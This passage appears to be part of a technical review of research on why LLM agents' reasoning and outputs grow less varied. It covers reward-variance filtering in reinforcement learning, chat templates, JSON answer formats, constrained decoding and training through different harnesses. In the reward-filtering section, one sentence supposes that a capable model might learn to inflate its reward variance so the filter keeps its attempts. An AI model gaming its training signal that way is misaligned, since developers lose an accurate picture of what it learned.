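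To test the explanation, the experimenters sorted tasks into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the combined KL and entropy gradient stayed flat. This happened with both PPO and GRPO.

The sizes of the gradients fit the explanation less well. *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier draft of the paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, plots the reward gradient on a scale that runs up to 24 for PPO and 9 for GRPO, while the scale for the KL and entropy gradient stops at 0.1. Both versions note that substantial reward gradients remain when reward variance is close to zero. If so, the KL and entropy terms probably didn't dominate the updates even then.

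Noise in the reward gradient is a more likely culprit. PPO's critic makes errors, so attempts that earn identical rewards can still receive different amounts of credit. GRPO in its original form divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels reward variance out of the bound and magnifies small accidental differences. Wang and colleagues include this kind of noise in their account, and offer a second bound for it. It limits the ratio of signal to noise to

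√G · √Var(R | x) / σ,

where G is the number of attempts and σ² is the part of the reward variance that comes from chance. But the total variance includes σ², so the limit is never below √G, or 4 with 16 attempts. The bound therefore can't establish that noise outweighs signal.

The claim that the KL penalty and entropy bonus erase mutual information is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to the reference model has similar mutual information. If the reference model's reasoning responds to the task, the KL penalty should therefore help keep the agent's reasoning responsive too. In their own comparison, runs that used an entropy bonus or a KL penalty as the remedy kept mutual information stable, while the untreated baseline lost it.

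### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy may work even if this explanation is incomplete. At each step, the software ranks tasks by the variance of their rewards and updates the model only on the fewest top-ranked tasks that account for a set share of the total variance. Suppose eight tasks have variances of 6, 5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the share is 90%. The total is 14, so the variances of the kept tasks must add up to at least 12.6, which takes the first three tasks. In one Sokoban experiment with this setting, the software kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of 8.

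The table summarizes the change in peak success rate for the nine setups that used text-only models, in percentage points.

| Environment | Average change | Setups that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | +10.7 | 8 of 9 |
| MetaMathQA | +3.2 | 8 of 9 |
| FrozenLake | +1.5 | 5 of 9 |
| Countdown | +0.5 | 5 of 9 |

Filtering helped the main model most in Sokoban, where its success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. The model had little room to improve in Countdown, where it already reached 97.9% without filtering. The model that reads images gained the most. Its success on FrozenLake rose from 19.5% to 79.0% with pictures of the board, and from 16.0% to 69.5% with text. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in Sokoban, because the model updated on fewer attempts.

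Many of the smaller differences could be noise. Each success rate comes from 512 test tasks, which gives a standard error of up to about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The main model's filtered Sokoban runs peaked at 23.6%, 28.9% and 38% in different experiments in the paper. The draft reported a gain of 2.3 points for GRPO on FrozenLake, but the published version reports a loss of 3.0. The published version still gives the draft's average gain for GRPO, 3.7 points, although its own figures average about 2.4.

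The filter also discards every task on which all attempts earn the same reward, including those on which all attempts fail. In the mathematics experiments on overtraining, penalizing all the attempts at such tasks increased the range of problems a model could solve. Filtering by variance loses that benefit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration, and that a capable model might learn to inflate the variance of its rewards so that the filter keeps its attempts.

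### Does low reward variance cause the collapse?

To test the cause directly, the experimenters divided Sokoban tasks into quarters by reward variance at each step and trained a separate agent on each quarter.

| Tasks used for training | Success | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

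Reward variance clearly affects both success and how much the reasoning depends on the task. But an agent trained on uninformative tasks would learn little even if its reasoning stayed responsive, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss of dependence caused the lower success.

Success and the mutual-information score do not always rise together. In one test, the experimenters kept all the tasks but trained only on the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. They also compared several filters on Sokoban and measured how many traces passed the matching test when each agent was at its best performance. The table shows five of these results.

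| Filter | Peak success | Traces matched to their prompt | Success later collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Highest reward variance, 90% share | 38% | 84% | No |
| Reward variance at least 20% of the largest | 45% | 36% | No |
| Half of tasks with the lowest reward variance | 29% | 47% | No |
| By length of trace | 16% | 91% | Yes |

Of all the agents in this comparison, the most successful had the least input-dependent traces, and the least successful had the most. Even training on the lowest-variance half of the tasks worked better than training on all of them, which the explanation wouldn't predict. Across all 12 setups, the rank correlation with success is about −0.16 for matching and about −0.05 for entropy. Twelve runs are too few to overturn the +0.39 from the other set, and measuring at the peak could miss a later decline. But these runs show that an agent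 can improve considerably while its traces become less specific to the task.

All these measurements come from the group that proposed the explanation. Wang and colleagues cite related findings by others, including a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues that describes "thought collapse" in agents that work from images. Such reports are evidence that the problem exists, but another group would have to repeat the experiments on reward variance to test the proposed cause.

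### When a shared template does harm

In a summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues compare template collapse to a student who memorizes a fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question. The comparison doesn't distinguish between reusing a procedure, which many tasks call for, and reusing a text. An agent that compares the average reward of every arm in a bandit, or checks every legal move in tic-tac-toe, can follow one outline each time and fill in different numbers or moves. Those details make its traces easy to match to their inputs, so the diagnostic wouldn't classify this as template collapse. It would flag traces without such details, such as "The box has to reach its goal."

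Reasoning traces that no longer respond to the task do harm only if the agent needed them to choose well. In the 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train some agents without reasoning.

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100% | 81% |
| Bandit with reversed rewards | 68% | 56% |
| Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |

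Reasoning helped in the bandit but made little difference in ordinary Sokoban, and the agents without it did better when the symbols changed. For comparison, the experimenters fine-tuned a model on a search program's Sokoban solutions, which contained actions but no reasoning, and it solved 74.6% of puzzles. Small agents may drift into generic text in Sokoban because their reasoning wasn't contributing much.

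Responding less to the input can even be sensible. *RAGEN-2* also tested FrozenLake with increasingly slippery ice, which reduced the agent's control over where it went. Mutual information fell steadily, as the noise explanation predicts. But it could also have fallen because an agent gains little from planning a route for each board when its moves hardly matter. The advantage of filtering disappeared when moves were 80% to 100% random, which fits both explanations.

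Shorter traces are weak evidence of harm for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues treat shrinking traces as a sign of template collapse, but traces shrank in all eight training runs they examined, including a Sokoban run with filtering, which is supposed to prevent template collapse. If an agent shortens "I should get to the left of the box and then push it right" to "Push right", its reasoning still depends on the puzzle.

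### Narrow environments and equal rewards

Sokoban has four moves and a few rules, but its boards are generated at random. An agent can meet a new situation in every game, so having few moves doesn't force it to write the same thing about every board. The experiment with four quarters most clearly separates the possible causes. All four agents had the same environment, model and interface, but those trained on tasks with nearly equal rewards wrote less specific traces. Low reward variance can therefore make traces depend less on the task even when the environment is no narrower.

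None of these studies varied task breadth while holding reward variance constant. In the 2025 experiments, training was stable in WebShop, which has real product listings and written requests, and unstable in the bandit and Sokoban. But rewards also varied more among attempts in WebShop, and the model was six times larger. A closer test kept the number of attempts per step fixed and changed how many starting boards they were spread over. With more boards and 4 attempts on each instead of 32, success rose from 20.2% to 25.4% on Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols and from 18.0% to 21.5% on FrozenLake, while ordinary Sokoban stayed at about 21%. More varied training situations seem to have helped the agents handle new ones, although Wang and colleagues measured only success.

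A narrow environment could still contribute indirectly, because an agent may soon master a small game and then earn the same reward on nearly all its attempts. In *RAGEN-2*, the number of tasks with no reward variance rose during training. A developer could then keep the environment narrow but make the tasks harder, so that some attempts still fail. Adding many new but equally easy tasks would leave the rewards just as uniform.

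## Answer formats and chat templates

Developers can also restrict an agent while it runs. When an agent calls a tool, three restrictions often apply at once. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The prompt requests a format, such as JSON. The decoder may block every token that would break that format. Each restriction could change which outputs the model is likely to produce.

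### Chat templates

Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations laid out in a fixed template, with special tokens at the start and end of each turn. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether this layout makes a model's outputs more alike. They gave models the same instructions in four kinds of prompt:

- The full chat template.
- A fake template, with the same layout but meaningless markers.
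- A minimal dialogue, with only the plain words "user" and "assistant" as labels.
- The bare instruction.

The main comparison was between the full template and the bare instruction, using five small chat models and nine tasks. In six of the tasks, the models wrote everyday sentences, explanations or stories. For these, the experimenters collected ten responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. In the other three tasks, the models wrote a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation. The experimenters collected 1,024 responses for each of these tasks, used GPT-4o to label each response by topic, place or title, and computed the entropy of the labels. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

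| Task | Measure | Full template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | Distance | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | Distance | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Short stories (ROCStory) | Distance | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Travel recommendations | Entropy | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Book recommendations | Entropy | 1.49 | 4.03 |

If the entropies are in nats, the model's book recommendations were as varied as an even spread over about 4 titles with the template and 56 without it. The paper's formula divides entropy by its maximum, which would cap the scores at 1, so the reported scores are probably undivided entropies. Across all five models, the bare instruction produced more variety than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons.

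The special tokens explain only part of the difference. In a smaller comparison with three models and three tasks, replacing the tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. The minimal dialogue produced more variety than either template, and the bare instruction produced the most. Evidently, even a plain-text hint of a conversation makes these models' outputs more alike.

Yun and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next token at each of the first 50 steps, averaged over 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, especially in the early steps. They suggest that the template narrows the range of continuations too soon. This would explain why raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Asking for creativity within the template had uneven effects. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the entropy of news topics rose from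 0.32 to 1.58, but the entropy of book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

A chat model that receives a bare instruction may be unsure whether to answer it, extend it or begin some other kind of document, so higher entropy at the start doesn't necessarily come from having more ideas. The experimenters didn't remove poor responses before measuring variety, and in a separate test the added variety didn't lead to better answers. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write 32 responses to each of 805 questions, with and without the template, and used a reward model to pick the best. The responses written with the template won more often, regardless of how many samples the reward model chose from.

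To find out how much depends on training, the experimenters fine-tuned one copy of this model with the template and another without it. The table shows three of the four combinations of training and use.

| Trained with template | Run with template | Explanations, distance | Book recommendations, entropy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 4.41 | 39% |
| Yes | No | 0.52 | 3.66 | 24% |
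| No | No | 0.59 | 3.93 | 44% |

Removing the template only at run time made the model's explanations more varied but greatly reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The copy trained and run without a template had both varied explanations and good accuracy, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between them. But book recommendations were less varied without the template in both cases, the reverse of the earlier result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experiment didn't include a model trained without the template and run with it, which would help show whether the template narrows outputs by itself or only after a model has been trained with it.

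### Asking for JSON

A request for a particular format can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". Each model answered each prompt four times in plain chat, with an instruction to reply in one word. The models then answered again with that instruction replaced by a request for JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or a word in square brackets. (YAML and CSV are two other common ways of writing data as text.)

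The main measure is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share among the answers of all the other models. "Oak" made up 94% of the answers to "Name a tree" in plain chat, so its surprisal is about 0.09 bits. An answer with a 1% share has 6.6 bits. The calculation also adds a small correction so that answers no other model gave have a finite score. Each answer is compared only with answers in the same format, such as JSON.

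Asking for JSON lowered average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which means that a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models' answers. The share of "serendipity", the most common reply to "Pick a word", rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal, in bits | Share of "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
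| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The changes in surprisal include only models that produced the requested format at least 90% of the time, because a model that rambled instead of writing CSV would otherwise have looked original. The falls for JSON and XML and the rise for square brackets were statistically significant. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the full set of prompts.

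Answering in JSON mostly strengthened existing preferences. The most common answer changed in only three of the 31 categories, and no answer had dominated in those three. Tested individually, only six of the 44 models changed significantly, all toward more common answers. The changes in the other 38 could be due to chance. The largest change was in DeepSeek V3.2, whose average surprisal fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits.

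Surprisal measures how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, so a model that always answers "gouda" when asked for a cheese has high surprisal but no variety. Parikh also reports the number of distinct answers divided by the number of attempts, which fell only from 0.42 in plain chat to 0.39 in JSON. For an average model, that is a drop from about 1.7 different answers in four attempts to 1.6. Some models lost more, including DeepSeek V3.2, which fell from 0.56 to 0.42. For most developers, the larger risk is that different models working together will make the same choice.

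A format can also replace a model's usual answer with a different one. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a color in plain chat but always did in JSON. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an uncommon answer in plain chat, then sampled each case 20 times in both formats. JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 76 of them, and in 29% of the cases the model switched to the most common answer in the field.

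### Why training on tool calls might be responsible

Parikh attributes most of the effect to training on tool calls. Models often have to write JSON and XML when they call functions or return data to software, but they mostly read YAML and CSV. Structure alone doesn't explain why JSON made answers more conventional, because YAML and CSV are also structured but didn't have similar effects. The difference between JSON and YAML was significant. A fixed slot for the answer doesn't explain the result alone either, because square brackets also provide one but made answers less conventional.

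Training on tool calls could have this effect if each field in the examples usually has one correct value, such as a city or order number. The model might then learn to give the most expected value whenever it writes JSON, even when many values would do. The study didn't examine training data, so this is only a possible mechanism.

All four data formats, including YAML and CSV, raised the share of "serendipity" in answers to "Pick a word". This suggests another influence: models may have learned during pretraining, before any training on tool calls, that values in data files tend to be conventional. The study used only one wording for each request and didn't test actual tool calls.

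Testing models before and after their tool training would help separate these explanations. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a later study with the same method, tested intermediate checkpoints from three open training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning moved their plain-chat answers toward the field's more than any other training stage did. Repeating the test with JSON requests could show whether the additional effect of JSON first appears in the stage that introduces tool calls.

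The later study also checked whether the one-word limit causes the agreement between models. When 105 models could reply at any length, "oak" came first in 95% of their answers about trees, compared with 94% under the limit. The limit did affect some names, since the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when it was removed.

However, choosing a one-word answer such as "oak" is not reasoning, because it involves no strategy that could be compared with another. These results are most relevant to the open choices an agent makes inside a tool call, such as a search term or a product to recommend. They provide no evidence about whether a model that writes JSON would use fewer methods on the tower problem.

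### How blocking tokens changes the odds

Asking a model for a format leaves every token possible, while a constrained decoder blocks some tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Together, these adjustments can distort the distribution of complete outputs, even though each one looks harmless.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, an example adapted from earlier work by Park and colleagues. Suppose a model writes each digit at random, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The format permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so 17 strings are valid. If the developer let the model write freely and discarded the invalid strings, each valid string would appear 1/17 of the time.

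A constrained decoder gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so the model still chooses each half the time. After a 0, the decoder forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears half the time and the 16 other valid strings share the remaining half.

| Output | Unrestricted | Invalid strings discarded | Invalid tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
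| Each other string starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking tokens lowers the entropy of the valid strings from about 4.1 bits to 3 bits in this example, but it can also raise entropy. If the model always followed a 1 with four more 1s, it could write only two valid strings, 00000 and 11111. Discarding invalid strings would leave these two in a ratio of 1 to 16, with an entropy of 0.32 bits. Blocking tokens would make them equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit.

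The general formula for a valid output y is

P_blocked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and ½ at each of the other four, so its probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. To avoid the distortion, the decoder would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would go on to produce valid output unaided. That chance is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, which restores the correct odds of 1 to 16.

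Calculating these chances exactly is impractical for a real model. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to estimate them from the state of the software that checks the format. On formulas and database queries, this made the average KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times lower than blocking alone did, and generation took at most 25% longer.

The distortion is small if the model already tends to follow the format. Because no Z can exceed 1, blocking makes every valid output at least as likely as it was without restrictions. Discarding invalid outputs does too. If the model produces valid output with probability c, the distributions from the two methods therefore overlap by at least c and differ by at most 1 − c in total variation distance. For a model that follows the format 98% of the time, the choice of method can change the probability of any set of outputs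 by at most 2 percentage points.

This may be why enforcing the format had so little additional effect in the one-word study. Parikh repeated the JSON test with an enforced schema on the 36 models whose providers support one. Average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.53 when the software also enforced it.

A model's output can lack variety under a constrained decoder, which permits every valid option but doesn't encourage the model to explore them. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model write 1,000 email addresses and 1,000 web color codes under such a decoder. They represented each format as a network of states and measured the share of states the samples visited. The email addresses covered only 19% of the states, and the color codes 17%.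 Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased these figures to 23% and 32%. None of the color codes used the HSL notation, which the format permits. The study didn't include samples generated without the decoder, so the model might have ignored the same options anyway.

### The dispute over accuracy

Most research on answer formats tests whether they make models less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues reported that format restrictions reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally reduce it more. They compared free-form answers with three ways of getting structured output: an instruction to use a format, a provider's "JSON mode", and a second step that converts a free-form answer into the format. Converting afterward had almost no effect on accuracy. JSON mode improved accuracy on some classification tasks.

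Part of the loss came from the order of the fields in the JSON responses. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it had reasoned. Some of the other losses may be due to parsing failures rather than reasoning. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but the paper also reports that 60% of the model's JSON responses couldn't be parsed.

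Kurt, whose company .txt sells software for structured generation, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One of the original prompts for JSON mode told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and repeated three tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 78% with enforcement and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These gains are too small to establish that enforcement helps, since even the largest, on last letters, is only about six of 150 answers. The results do suggest that poor prompts caused much of the original loss for this model. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepts that the first study had major flaws but still reaches the conclusion in its title.

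The two sides partly measured different things. Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the decoder together, while Kurt's last-letter test used the same JSON prompt with and without enforcement. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of requesting and enforcing a format separately for six open models. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

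There were exceptions in both directions. When the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. *Constrained Decoding* had six Qwen models reason freely about last letters, then put their answers in JSON. With matched prompts, enforcing the format and the number of letters raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. The paper's proof keeps the reasoning trace fixed and assumes that the format permits the correct answer, so it doesn't cover a decoder that restricts the reasoning itself.

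The paper also tested forcing each reasoning trace to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points. The paper warns that such restrictions may exclude other valid ways of reasoning, though it didn't count how many different ways the models used.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm when a model has little capacity to spare. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. It included a detailed prose prompt with the same analysis requirements as the JSON prompt, to separate the effect of the format from that of longer instructions.

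| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss came largely from reaching the output limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini's loss remained even when Fan raised the limit enough to avoid this. The results support a difference between models, but they don't establish that capacity is the reason. Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally accurate with ordinary reasoning, so nobody could have predicted from that accuracy that only Haiku would struggle with JSON.

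In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when the software forced it to reply with a function call. When the model could choose whether to use the function, it usually didn't, and its accuracy was 57%. The forced replies usually contained only the call's arguments, leaving no visible reasoning whose diversity could be assessed.

These accuracy figures don't measure variety, since a model can stop using a valid strategy without becoming less accurate. A model might also lose accuracy in JSON because it runs out of tokens, while still trying all its strategies. The one-word prompts have no wrong answers, so a drop in the variety of answers to them has no direct bearing on accuracy.

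### Reasoning first and formatting later

A developer can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. In Fan's experiments, this recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues had models either write a hidden reasoning trace before the formatted answer, or answer freely in a first call and convert the answer in a second. Both methods recovered most of the accuracy that open models had lost. The late enforcement that Nguyen and colleagues tested similarly separates reasoning from formatting, but within a single response.

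No published study appears to have measured how varied reasoning traces are when a model reasons freely before formatting its answer. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared the length of hidden traces with and without a requested format. Across more than 28,000 pairs, the lengths had a correlation of 0.72, and at most about 3% of sentences mentioned the format. The models seem to have put similar effort into each problem in both cases. However, traces of equal length can use different strategies, and a set of traces can become more alike without becoming shorter.

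When a model has no hidden reasoning trace, the answer format can change the method it uses. On logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-form answers by filling in a table before working through the clues, and early mistakes in the table spread. When the prompt requested JSON with a field for reasoning, the model worked through the clues in order and became more accurate. Lee and colleagues describe this as redirecting the model to a better strategy. They didn't count strategies, so the model might have switched from one usual method to another without its reasoning becoming more or less varied.

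For a single question, the two-call method preserves the variety of reasoning because the first prompt doesn't mention the format and no decoder enforces one. The distribution of traces is therefore the same as it would be without structured output. A hidden trace offers weaker protection because the model reads the format request before it starts to reason.

An agent that works in a loop loses some of this protection even with two calls. After its first action, the context contains a formatted tool call and usually a formatted result, and both may influence what it writes next. An experimenter could test this with the replay method described earlier, replaying the history once with the original JSON and once with the same information in plain prose. If the correct traces used fewer strategies after the JSON version than after the prose version, the format would have narrowed the agent's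 later reasoning.

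## Training through one harness or several

Asking a model for JSON can change its answers without any training. Developers usually also train an agent on rollouts from a particular harness, which has its own commands, prompts and error messages. If the agent then does badly in another harness, its reasoning may have narrowed, or it may only be struggling with unfamiliar commands.

### Knowing the fix and carrying it out

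Suppose a coding agent works out that a shop's software wrongly rejects orders on the last day of a sale because it only accepts dates before the end date, not the end date itself. The agent then writes a shell command with an unclosed quotation mark, so the file never changes and the tests fail, as they would for an agent that had no idea what was wrong.

Lee and colleagues' *Learning What vs. Learning How* distinguishes task competence, the knowledge and reasoning needed to solve a task, from interface competence, the ability to carry out a solution through a particular harness. An agent needs both, so its success rate is roughly the product of the two. If it finds the right solution to 40% of tasks and can carry out 20% of its solutions, it succeeds on 8% of tasks.

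An agent could do a task very well with one reliable strategy, so success across harnesses is only indirect evidence of how varied its reasoning is.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks: MedAgentBench (patient records), AppWorld, Reasoning Gym (automatically generated puzzles) and BFCL (function calls). For each benchmark, they trained through three harnesses and kept a fourth for testing. On the multi-turn BFCL tasks, the harnesses differed only in their instructions, the syntax of calls and the layout of results.

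### Different harnesses, different solved tasks

Even before training, the model's success rate on MedAgentBench depended heavily on the harness. The model succeeded on about 36% of attempts through PARITY, the benchmark's own harness, in which the agent writes requests as plain text, and on about 4% through Terminus-2, in which it writes terminal commands inside JSON.

The model also solved some tasks through the weaker harnesses that it missed through the best one. With four attempts per harness, it solved 38 of 61 tasks through PARITY and another 8 through the other two training harnesses. Those 8 were 17% of all the tasks it solved. The same share was 11% on multi-turn BFCL and 5% on Reasoning Gym.

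Extra attempts probably explain part of this, because the model tried each task twelve times across three harnesses instead of four times through one. If a task had a 10% success rate through every harness, the model would fail all four PARITY attempts 66% of the time. It would then have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the other eight.

Results from a larger model are harder to explain this way. With greedy decoding and one attempt per harness at each AppWorld task, Qwen3-32B solved 49 tasks through its best harness and another 40 through the other two. Changing the harness can therefore produce usefully different attempts from the same weights. But Lee and colleagues counted solved tasks, which doesn't show whether the model used different strategies or simply made different mistakes with the commands.

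### Distillation through one harness

The experimenters then had Qwen3-32B attempt the training tasks through each harness, and fine-tuned copies of the smaller model on Qwen3-32B's successful rollouts. The table shows success on multi-turn BFCL, averaged over four training runs. Native function calls use the model's built-in format for calling tools.

| Harnesses used in training | Function calls | JSON | Python-style calls | XML (held out) |
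|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| Function calls | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| JSON | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 15.8% |
| Python-style calls | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 17.8% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 20.5% |

Training only on function calls nearly eliminated the agent's success when it had to use JSON, although the available functions and the checks were the same. Training with all three harnesses improved success with each of them, but didn't help with XML, which wasn't one of the three.

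The combined training set was also larger, with 1,395 demonstrations compared with 386 to 593 for each single harness. A comparison on MedAgentBench held the number of demonstrations at 150. The model trained on three harnesses succeeded 35% of the time through function calls, compared with 45% for the model trained only on function calls. But it beat that model by larger margins through PARITY (63% against 29%) and Terminus-2 (12% against 0%).

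Training through several harnesses didn't always preserve performance in an unfamiliar one. On the easier Reasoning Gym puzzles, the success rate in Aider, the held-out harness, fell from 20.8% to 13.1% after training through three harnesses, and to below 3% after training through any single harness. A second student model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 16.4% to zero in Aider after three-harness training.

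### Harness rehearsal

To find out whether such failures come from lost knowledge, Lee and colleagues devised harness rehearsal. The agent practices using a harness on exercises whose instructions already contain the solution. In one BFCL exercise, the agent lists the files in a folder, takes the first name that doesn't start with a dot, and creates a new file with that name in its title. It has to read the result of the first call, but it doesn't have to decide what to do. In Reasoning Gym, the agent just copies a given answer into a file.

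The experimenters combined rehearsal in a target harness with ordinary task demonstrations from other harnesses. In the first BFCL run, where the target harness used function calls, success was 8.5% after the demonstrations alone, 32.5% after rehearsal alone and 58.8% after both. The table shows averages over four runs.

| Benchmark and target harness | Starting model | Demonstrations only | Rehearsal only | Both |
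|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, function calls | 44.6% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 40.5% |
| Reasoning Gym (easy), Terminus-2 | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| Reasoning Gym (hard), Terminus-2 | 16.4% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 28.8% |

The combination may work so much better than either part because the agent must both solve a task and carry out the solution, so its success rate is the product of the two rates. For example, if the earlier agent can solve 40% of tasks and carry out 20% of its solutions, it succeeds on 8% of tasks. If rehearsal raises the second rate to 80%, success rises to 32%. If demonstrations instead raise the first rate to 70%, success rises only to 14%. Using both raises it to 56%.

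On BFCL, though, much of the apparent gain restored an ability the model had lost. The starting model already succeeded 44.6% of the time, but training on demonstrations from the other harnesses made it worse at function calling. In the worst runs, about 40% of its turns contained a call written as text, in the JSON or Python style it had practiced, instead of a native call. With rehearsal, this share fell to about 1%.

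Several results support the view that rehearsal mainly taught the interface. Practicing in JSON instead of function calls lowered function-call success. On MedAgentBench, the exercises covered four of the ten task types, but adding rehearsal to demonstrations raised success on the other six from 8.5% to 42.2%. On Reasoning Gym, rehearsal rollouts that failed the check, mostly because of a wrong final answer, still provided about 80% of the benefit.

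Interface practice alone could also cause a collapse. The BFCL model's success through JSON fell from 33.5% to zero after it rehearsed only function calls, in exercises that involved almost no problem-solving. A collapse in another harness is therefore weak evidence that an agent has lost ways of reasoning. The success of the combined training shows that a model can keep useful knowledge despite such a failure, but it doesn't show whether the model kept one strategy or several.

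Rehearsal can also teach broader working habits. Two models demonstrated the MedAgentBench exercises. The smaller one took a median of 17 turns per exercise and once took 287, while Qwen3-32B usually took 4. Adding the smaller model's rollouts to the demonstrations lowered success through PARITY, which the exercises didn't use, from 63.5% to 52.5%, whereas adding Qwen3-32B's rollouts raised it to 70.2%.

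### Reinforcement learning through one harness

Reinforcement learning through a single harness did not cause comparable damage. The table compares reinforcement learning with distillation on the easier Reasoning Gym puzzles. All training used Terminus-2.

| Training | Terminus-2 | mini-swe-agent | Goose | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Distillation | 52.9% | 57.1% | 26.8% | 2.4% |
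| Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 59.9% | 28.7% | 22.0% |

Distillation taught the model more about Terminus-2 but left it almost never succeeding through Aider. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded about as often or slightly more often through the other harnesses. Similarly, in the search experiment, imitation narrowed an agent's queries but reinforcement learning did not.

Learning from its own attempts may have helped the model keep its existing habits, but reinforcement learning also differed from distillation in other ways. Distillation trained the model to predict the whole rollout, including the harness's messages, while reinforcement learning trained it only on text it wrote, and at a tenth of the learning rate. Lee and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning on BFCL, where distillation did some of its worst harm.

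The benefits of reinforcement learning through a single harness didn't always transfer to other harnesses. On MedAgentBench, training through the PARITY harness raised success through that harness from 36.1% to 59.8%. Success through XML, which was held out, rose from 50.1% to 57.2%, but success through Terminus-2 and function calls barely changed.

The experimenters also trained the model distilled on three harnesses with reinforcement learning, either through one harness or through all three, using the same number of rollouts. On MedAgentBench, the success rate through function calls rose from 56.4% to 85.7% after training through all three, compared with 61.4% after training through PARITY alone and 66.9% through Terminus-2 alone. Training through all three had no clear advantage on Reasoning Gym.

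### What other developers report

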